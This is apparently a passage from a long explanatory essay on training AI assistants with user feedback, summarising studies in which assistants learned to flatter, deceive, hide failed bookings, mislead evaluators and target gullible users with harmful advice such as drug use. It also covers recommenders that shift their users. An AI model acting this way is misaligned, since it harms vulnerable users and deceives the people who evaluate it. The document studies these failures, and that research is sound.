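If the simulated user gave a 9 with probability 0.5, a 7 with probability 0.3 and a 2 with probability 0.2, the reward was 7.0. A conversation's score was the average reward over its replies. The researchers then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They updated the assistant on those examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, and used the updated assistant in the next round.

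The researchers simulated the button in this roundabout way because the models playing users were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real people do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the users. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played them in the setting about risky actions, where Llama's users were not realistic enough.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest ratings, because a developer would probably release that one. They used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often that version's conversations were harmful.

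### What the assistant learned in each setting

In the first version of the experiment, every user was gameable. The assistant's behaviour got worse within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on.

In therapy talk, users said they badly wanted to give in to a problem such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and they rated the assistant higher if it supported this. One user, a chef, had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose and was nervous about a visit from a food critic. The trained assistant told him that a small hit was a great idea. Another user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling stolen medication to pay for lottery tickets, and the assistant advised her on how to avoid notice.

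In the booking setting described earlier, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to hide the failure from them, even though the tool's error message often included an instruction not to give false information.

The setting for advice on risky actions most clearly shows a reply changing the user before the user reacts. The users were undecided, such as an organ transplant patient who wanted to skip a day of the medicine that prevents rejection. After the assistant replied, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that estimate to randomly decide whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant therefore got higher ratings by making the risky choice more likely, and it learned to leave out the risks. The transplant patient skipped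 the dose and came back delighted, but organ rejection, if it followed, would have come long after the last rating.

In the political setting, the assistant inferred users' views from their questions and learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme. When a user suggested that effective leaders had been willing to use force, the trained assistant praised Stalin.

These habits carried over to problems the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, an assistant trained only on risky-action advice also lied consistently about bookings. In a product, feedback on one kind of conversation could therefore change the assistant's behaviour in another, where nobody is looking for trouble.

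### When only 2% of users are gameable

Few real people would thank a therapist for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Most rated the assistant higher for good advice, but a gameable minority rated it higher for encouragement. The assistant could read a short memory about each user, with details such as age, job, history and character traits. The gameable users had traits such as taking the therapist's words as absolute truth, while the others had traits such as being open to new ways of managing stress.

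When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the rest. In a post about their work, Williams and colleagues say the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how much the assistant harmed those users.

The researchers illustrated the result with two versions of a man called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. One version was independent and the other gullible, but both sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The assistant praised the independent Mateo for recognizing the harm and offered to help him find the causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance. In another test, the assistant advised a user with no stored memory against trying methamphetamine. After the researchers added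 two lines of memory describing a dependent, trusting person, it recommended the drug.

A small calculation shows when such targeting pays. Let q be the chance that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can see. Let G be the rating gained by steering a gameable user and L the rating lost by trying to steer anyone else. Steering raises the expected rating when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G is 4 points and L is 6, q must exceed 60%. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are gameable. Steering all 10,000 would gain 800 points and lose 58,800. But if some trait appears in 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others, it marks 180 gameable users and 98 ordinary ones, so q is about 65% for anyone who has it. Steering only the users with the trait gains 720 points and loses 588, for a net gain of 132, though the 98 ordinary users also get the harmful reply. If the trait appeared in 5% of ordinary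 users instead, q would fall to 27% and steering would lose more points than it gained.

The share of gameable users therefore matters less than how reliably the assistant can identify them. Williams and colleagues are more careful about this in the version published in 2025. They changed "will learn" to "can learn" in describing the 2% result, and added that the incentive to target gameable users depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

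They also suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. Even if only 2% of its conversations were with gameable users, a service that trains on ten million would have 200,000 of them, which is plenty to learn from. The experiment's method of choosing examples may also have helped. Out of every 1,600 conversations, 32 would be with gameable users and 200 would become training examples. At first the assistant gives good advice, which gameable users rate poorly, so most of those 32 conversations could land in the lowest-rated sixteenth, which is used for training. They could then make up as much as 16% of the training examples, and each would train the assistant not to give good advice to people like that. This is an inference from the method, but a product that trains only on strong reactions would also tend to overrepresent unusual users.

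### How strong the cue has to be

Calling a user gullible is an obvious hint, so Williams and colleagues tried several others. In one test, the two groups differed only in the color of objects in their profiles. Gameable users had red objects, such as a lucky red armband, and the others had blue ones. The assistant learned to harm the red group faster than it had learned to harm users whose profiles described them as gullible. One possible reason is that a safety-trained model is especially careful with someone it identifies as gullible. The color test also suggests that a cue need not be related to vulnerability, as long as it predicts the feedback.

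In other tests, the researchers removed the memory, leaving the assistant with only the user's words. It quickly learned to tell the groups apart when their opening messages differed clearly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones.

In the hardest test, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the assistant could learn about a user only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with the other users, who would have preferred good advice, because it guessed wrong about them.

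In all these tests, half the users were gameable, while the 2% result relied on explicit descriptions in the assistant's memory. No reported test combines a rare group with a faint cue, and the calculation above suggests that the combination is much harder. If the assistant still steered 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others when only 2% of users were gameable, just 7% of the people it steered would be gameable, and its ratings would fall. Training would then push it to wait for clearer evidence before steering, or to stop steering. Williams and colleagues also expect the two rates to change with the share of gameable users.

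A real assistant might still find clear evidence, since it can have months of conversations to draw on and people who want encouragement often ask for it outright. But the experiment doesn't measure how well ordinary chat histories predict who will reward bad advice.

### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets comparing safer and less safe replies, in the hope of stopping the assistant from exploring the worst behaviours. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

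The two kinds of data probably conflict less than their labels suggest. Safety datasets mostly teach a model how to handle general requests, while the simulated users taught it how to respond to one kind of person in one kind of conversation, and a large enough model can learn both.

### Filtering with a judge

Their second attempt used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a longer set of written principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried counting the removed conversations as negative examples, both alone and with the five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed for different reasons in different settings.

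In therapy talk and politics, the conversations that the judge let through were much less harmful than the assistant's usual output, yet the assistant still became extreme. For example, suppose the assistant can give three replies to someone who wants to overspend. "Stick to your budget" gets a rating of 3, "it's your money and your decision" gets 5, and "buy it, you deserve it" gets 8. The judge removes every example of the third reply, but this does nothing to discourage the assistant from writing it. In the remaining data, the second reply still has a higher rating than the first, so training moves the assistant toward agreement, and it writes the third reply more often.

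Williams and colleagues give much the same explanation. The judge eventually removed almost all of the therapy conversations. Its cutoff on the five-point scale was already strict, at roughly the level of harm the assistant caused before training. They conclude that removing harmful examples may not be enough. Developers may also have to make sure that users don't consistently rate slightly worse replies above slightly better ones, which is much harder.

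In the booking and risky-action settings, the judge missed the problem. The researchers showed it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors from the user counts as deception. It caught the lies about bookings, and the assistant stopped telling them but learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. Before training, the assistant mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training on user feedback alone, it claimed to have found a $50 pass. After training with the judge, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

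That last reply is harder to object to than the lie, because a considerate friend might say the same thing. It is steering because the assistant hid the failed search and used the user's own worry to make the failure irrelevant. The user would probably have discovered the lie on reaching the cinema, but a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that anything went wrong.

Counting removed conversations as negative examples resembles the change Cursor made when Composer was avoiding hard tasks by making broken tool calls. That change worked because software can detect every invalid call. But if a judge misses the subtle version of a behaviour, it can penalize only the obvious one, and training then favors the subtle version.

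### What standard tests missed

A developer might hope to catch such a model before release. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user mentions a belief. The second checks whether it gives kinder feedback on a piece of work when the user says they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model finishes 400 sentences 25 times each, and the score is how often at least one of the 25 endings is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

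| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky-action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

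The model that lied about bookings had the same scores as the original. The one that harmed 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. The model trained with safety data scored best on two tests and second best on the third, although the safety data had done little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

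The tests probably missed the harm because nothing in them resembled a gameable user. In a comment on the researchers' post, a reader asked what would happen if the tests included the traits that set off the harmful behaviour. One of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse, and thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly against every user's stored memory. Such tests would still miss some harm, for the same reason the judge did. An outside tester could not easily run them, because only the developer has the conversations the model learned from.

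### The reasons the models wrote down

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had never done in training. Its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this person, and the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one explanation, it claimed that the doctors were wrong and it was right.

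Openly exploitative reasoning was rare, so a monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. But the written reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, since models' explanations don't always match the process that produced the answer. The researchers had also used a prompt that repeatedly asked the model why it wanted each of its goals, because the model wrote little of interest otherwise.

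### How much the simulation can show

The most serious objection is that the researchers wrote the result into the simulated users. In one version of therapy talk, for example, they told the rating model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so it isn't surprising that training produced an assistant that affirmed overspending.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how common it would be. Their argument holds if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They expect some users to do so because people like validation, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything an assistant does, and because a few may want to corrupt it. Studies of real people support the first reason. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, people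 rated flattering replies more highly. Testing the whole process on real people would be expensive, and deliberately training an assistant on the feedback of people in distress would be hard to justify ethically.

The reply makes a convincing case that gameable users exist, but it doesn't settle how much difference they would make. In the simulation, these users gave feedback in every conversation and consistently rated harmful encouragement well. Real people may welcome bad advice one day and complain about it a few days later, or never give feedback. This objection applies less to the booking result, since almost anyone would be happier to hear that a table is reserved than that the system is down. But a real customer who arrives at a restaurant to find no reservation will probably come back and say so, which no simulated customer could do.

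User feedback was also the only reward in the experiment, except in the runs with safety data. Companies usually combine it with other rewards. For instance, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to several existing ones. A strong competing reward might have prevented much of the behavior the simulation produced, although one based only on how replies looked could fail as the judge did.

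The models were small by the standards of 2024, and the gap between them and the largest systems is much wider now. The researchers repeated the training on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in all three. They tuned these runs less carefully and regard the results as a lower bound. The effect is therefore not specific to Llama, but we don't know from these runs what happens in models a hundred times larger. Larger models are better at inferring traits from text, which would help them find gameable users, but their safety training may also be harder to undo.

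Most of the training looked only one or two steps ahead. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not significantly greater than in the shorter runs. They attribute this to their training method, a plausible but untested explanation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow forms of influence, such as building up someone's dependence over weeks.

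The researchers also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai. They say Chai's training for engagement could have contributed. The overlap is weak evidence, because companion apps attract lonely and distressed people, and a chatbot can go along with a user's harmful ideas without such training.

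### Misleading real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), published two months before the preprint, reports an experiment with real people, though they were paid evaluators. The researchers asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right. They did not tell the models to mislead anyone or choose a reward that encouraged it.

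One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other using a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two replies and pick the better one. A second model wrote short programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

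The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the code. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether a reply came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong replies they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
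| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models became barely more accurate. With the specific reward, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Training had turned something like reply A in the earlier example into reply B. Evaluators caught 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%.

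Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained. Those judging code also spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests, so a few careless evaluators do not explain the increase. The programming result is the least certain, because it rests on ten people and has a p-value of 0.049. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

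The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence than the original model and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled, less readable code with fewer separate functions, and its faulty programs still passed the evaluators' tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

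Most people take about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The results therefore apply best to people who can't check an answer properly, which includes many users of an assistant but not an expert with plenty of time.

Williams and colleagues think these results understate the risks of training on user feedback, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can't adapt to that person. They are right about targeting, but evaluators may be easier to fool than users about errors of fact. For example, a user has to run the program and may discover a fault that the evaluator missed.

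## Shifts that build up across conversations and model updates

Most of the effects described so far end once the user has reacted, but some last longer. Someone who has used an assistant for six months may ask it different questions, check its answers less often and thank it more readily than in the first week. Each new version of the model then learns from the reactions of people whom earlier versions have changed.

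Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distribution shift, meaning a change in a system's future inputs or users that the system itself has caused. The distribution is the mix of cases the system handles. If a crash-prediction program trained on summer roads is used in snow, the mix has shifted, but not because of the program. If drivers heed its warnings and crash less often, the program has caused a shift, in this case a good one.

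One of the two forms of shift is covariate shift, a change in who uses the system. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users are easygoing and react positively to 80% of replies, while the other 400 are demanding and react positively to 40%. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, the average label is 0.64. If half of the demanding users then switch to another assistant, the average rises to 0.70, although the remaining users are no happier.

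Concept shift is a change in how the same people respond to the same thing. Reply A in the earlier spreadsheet example was wrong 30% of the time and got an average label of 0.62, because users noticed every error. If months of smooth, confident answers led those users to check less and notice only one error in three, the same reply would get an average of 0.74.

Such shifts can happen even if training doesn't reward the system for causing them. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner starts causing them because they raise its score. Myopic training should keep this incentive hidden from the learner, as explained earlier, and in their experiments it often did, but not always.

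### A learner that plays against its past self

The researchers built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Here the agent plays against its own previous choice, with these rewards:

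| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect, which counts as passing. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances, much as an assistant would if it accepted a worse label today to make a user easier to please next month.

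Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learners' settings. The ordinary training inside this loop stays myopic. With large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate.

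The table suggests how this can happen. In a group of cooperators, each agent earns 0. An agent that starts to defect earns 1/2 in that round, and the outer loop may copy it. If it keeps defecting, it earns −1/2 from the next round on, less than the cooperators, so the outer loop tends to replace it. No learner's own training gives it credit for future rewards, but the learners that survive are those whose past choices left them in a good position.

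Krueger and colleagues think two features of the outer loop matter. First, it can score learners over a longer period than their own training does. When they used a different outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds, agents again learned to cooperate, but not when that loop maximized reward over only one round. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

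That correlation can cause failures even without an outer loop. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate, though here it chose at random a tenth of the time. With γ at zero, it failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time, and in ten of thirty runs in a larger set that included those five. If both previous choices were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Its estimates for the two actions then stay close, and it never settles on defecting. This result is fragile, because without special starting conditions the agent always learned to defect.

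In the other unit test, the learner only makes predictions. It guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and, if the other number has a variance of 1, removes an error of 1 in the next round. Under ordinary training the learner kept its guess at zero, but population-based training with many learners often raised it.

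### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. They also become more interested in its topic, which imitates the finding that people more readily believe claims they have seen before. The site therefore produces both covariate shift and concept shift. The researchers stress that they built it to do so, because they were testing whether an outer loop would increase the shift.

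Researchers trained twenty networks at a time to predict clicks and repeated the experiment twenty times, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests moved further from where they began. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

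The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, networks trained with the outer loop caused less shift than the others. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If the same were true of assistants, a developer could test a small, weak model and wrongly conclude that the training method was safe. But the site is very crude, and the pattern held only when the reader types started out about equally common and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

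The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which puts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that moves in next instead of its own, so the outer loop no longer favors cooperation. Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, and with it Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

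Context swapping didn't work on the news site. It made no significant difference to the shift with the outer loop, and mostly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues believe it doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site come to have different audiences. One copy might end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly people who read about politics, so swapping would keep moving a network that has learned to serve one audience to a different one.

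### Recommenders that plan ahead

A system can also learn to shift its users without an outer loop if its own training counts future rewards. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders that change people's opinions so that later recommendations get more engagement. They call this user tampering. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user thirty political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for each click.

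A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's political views.

Showing this left-wing user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. The recommender can recover that loss over the next fifteen left-wing posts if the right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on each by more than two percentage points. A recommender that considered only the next click would never accept the initial loss, but the researchers' Q-learning recommender counted later clicks and learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it used left-wing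 and centrist posts to find out which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training. With a centrist, whom opposing posts couldn't polarize, it showed posts that matched the user's taste.

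The recommender gained little by polarizing people. A simple rule, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept to the source with the best record, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the harmful strategy even though a much less harmful one was nearly as good. It also means that, in this simulation, forbidding the harmful strategy would have barely reduced the recommender's rewards.

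As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users. They trained on just five user profiles with three news sources, and used a simple form of Q-learning instead of the deep networks that large platforms use. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to polarize people if they respond this way, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

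Kasirzadeh and Evans say that an algorithm exploits user tampering if it would have learned something different in a world where recommendations couldn't change people. Researchers can simulate that world but can't create it on a real platform, so experiments there can only test whether a recommender changes its users at all.

### Experiments on real platforms

Several large experiments on recommendation algorithms found little or no change in people's political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube's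 interface, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. But people watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so these experiments can't rule out an effect that takes months.

A longer experiment on X did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Neither party identification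 nor hostility between the parties changed significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This could also help explain the null result at Meta, because an experiment that only turns an algorithm off would not detect changes that persist without it.

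Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may not be typical. The experiment also doesn't show that X's algorithm learned to change opinions because doing so increased engagement. The algorithm could have favored conservative posts for other reasons and changed people's opinions as a side effect.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) trace a feedback loop from start to finish in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. To reduce late-night use, a short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, and it did so between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose 14.75% among users who got the boost, and their overall use rose 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

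The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more of the same kind of content. On this account, the users' tastes hadn't changed and the recommender had only learned more about them, so the result is good evidence of a feedback loop but not of concept shift.

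An assistant could produce the same reversal. Suppose it began suggesting breaks to people who chat late at night. Their replies would enter the logs, and a continuation label would reward whichever way of suggesting a break kept them talking.

### What repeated retraining settles on

There is a mathematical theory of systems that learn from data they have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Developers usually respond by retraining on new data and releasing the model again:

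θᵢ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the current model, D(θᵢ) is the data that people produce while it is in use, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. The argmin picks the model with the lowest average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues found that, roughly, a model's influence on the data has to be small enough for retraining to converge to a stable model.

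For example, suppose an assistant estimates the share of users who prefer long answers, and writes longer answers when the estimate is higher. Users get used to what they receive, so the true share is 0.4 + 0.5 × the estimate. If the assistant starts with an estimate of 0.2, the true share becomes 0.5. Retraining raises the estimate to 0.5, which raises the share to 0.65, then 0.725, and so on until both settle at 0.8. The estimate is then correct, so the prediction error is zero, even though half of the people who prefer long answers do so only because of the assistant.

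*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts stability with performative optimality, where a model has the lowest loss on the data it would produce. In the example, with squared error as the loss, the stable estimate of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.16. An estimate of 1 has a lower loss, 0.10, because it raises the share to 90%, and people who nearly all want the same thing are easier to predict. Retraining never finds this solution because each round treats the current users as fixed. A developer could find it by trying several estimates on real users and keeping the one with the lowest error.

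More recent work suggests that retraining can be stable even when the model's influence is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining with suitable regularization, a penalty that restrains how a model fits its data, converges to the direction of a "stable signal" if one exists. A stable signal is roughly a pattern that doesn't come from the model's own influence. The paper applies the same idea to language models trained on model-written text. Loops of this kind therefore need not be unstable, but a stable loop may still be bad for users. If people steadily prefer agreement, for instance, retraining could converge on a model that agrees with them.

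### Release tests as an outer loop

Developers of assistants try several models on real users and keep the one that does best. As described earlier, Chai compared reward models in live tests, Meta compared successive character models, and OpenAI relied partly on an A/B test when it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Each model's training may be myopic, but the choice between models can depend on everything that happened to users during the test. Choosing which model to release could therefore act as an outer loop, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have tested it on an assistant.

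Suppose two candidate models both receive an average label of 0.70 in the first week. One writes in a way that gradually discourages users from checking its answers, and by the fourth week its average label is 0.74. Myopic training gave its early replies no credit for that gain, but a developer who compares the candidates in the fourth week will release it, and its successors will probably inherit the habit.

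The analogy is limited because population-based training in the unit tests needed large populations and short intervals to make learners fail, whereas a company may compare only a few candidates every few weeks. Cursor's five-hour loop for Composer is much faster, but it includes a set of tests before each release. Frequent updates would add pressure to shift users only if users' reactions also decided which versions were kept.

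Standard A/B tests may also provide some protection, because they resemble context swapping. If each test assigns users to candidates afresh, a candidate doesn't keep the users it has influenced. If a candidate takes a month to make people less critical, that change won't help it in a one-week test. A thirty-day test like Chai's gives such changes more time to affect the results. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore also reward slow changes in people.

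How a developer averages the labels also matters. In the example where 200 demanding users leave, the average among the remaining users rises from 0.64 to 0.70. If the developer instead counts the users who left and gives them a label of 0, the average falls to 0.56. Counting everyone assigned to a version therefore removes most of the reward for driving people away, but it doesn't correct for changes in the people who stay.

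Assigning users to new groups for each test doesn't undo changes that happened before it. After a year of flattering replies, most users in both groups will be used to flattery, and a more candid model may lose even if newcomers would have preferred it. The Q-learning agents had a similar problem, because their own cooperation had created the circumstances in which cooperating looked better. Developers could look for this effect by comparing results from new and long-standing users, though the two groups may differ for other reasons.

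### Do people who use chatbots change?

Concept shift matters in an assistant only if its users change how they behave, and on some measures they hardly do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The user base as a whole changed considerably. Simple factual lookups, for example, fell from 62% of tasks to 49%. But the changes within individual users were only about a third as large, and the overall trends came mostly from newcomers with different habits. A developer that saw its average label rise over the same months could easily credit a model update when the cause was a change in who was using the product.

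The researchers didn't study why the newcomers were different, so the shift may have had nothing to do with Copilot's behavior. They also measured message length, topics and task completion, but not trust, thanks or how often people checked an answer. Users could become much less critical without any of the measured quantities changing.

These findings also matter for some of the training methods described earlier. The people in WildChat mostly resemble Copilot's heaviest users, so a model trained on their conversations may learn what satisfies experienced users and get little practice with the people most likely to miss its mistakes.

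Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, also found that habits form early. The 7,955 WildChat users they studied settled into ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, and wordings from those conversations came up 5 to 50 times more often later on. But when people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again. If a new model disrupts people's habits, its first few weeks may have an unusually large influence on how they use it, and developers tend to test it during those same weeks. The evidence is correlational, though, and people who chose to move to GPT-4 may already have been inclined to experiment.

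Smaller studies describe chatbots and users adjusting to each other. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked over several sessions with a human-like chatbot named Day. When they gave short answers, Day asked for more, and when they set clear limits, it dropped the topic. The participants learned when to lead and when to let Day lead, though one said she felt "dragged" along by its pace. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) theorizes that memory strengthens this mutual adjustment, because the chatbot adapts to the phrasings a person accepts or retries while the person adapts to the chatbot, until the range of things they do together narrows. The paper does not measure how much the range narrows.

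People can also resist these shifts. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice that a platform is shifting their opinions and use it less to limit the effect. This gives the platform a reason to avoid influence that people notice, but not influence they miss.

Few studies follow both people and AI systems for long enough to show whether these shifts build up. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI systems working together. Neither side adapted in 23 of them, and both adapted in only seven. Almost none measured whether the combined performance of person and system improved over time.

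## Telling harmful steering from good help

An assistant can change what a user believes, and be thanked for it, by clearing up a confusion or by misleading the user convincingly. Krueger and colleagues, who studied how systems shift their own users, write that developers shouldn't try to prevent changes in people's preferences that come from "good arguments or evidence". They call a shift desirable when it serves the system's goal, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer crashes. For an assistant this mostly restates the problem, because its goal is to help, and people disagree about when changing someone's mind has helped them.

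Good help and harmful steering can both lead a user to say thanks. For example, a student thinks that 6 ÷ ½ is 3. A tutor asks how many half pizzas there are in six pizzas, and the student counts twelve, sees the mistake and says thanks. Meanwhile, the assistant from the spreadsheet example suspects that cell B4 is causing the error, a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time. It names B4 without mentioning any doubt, and the user says thanks. A good criterion should allow the tutor's influence but not the assistant's.

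### Asking the user, before or after

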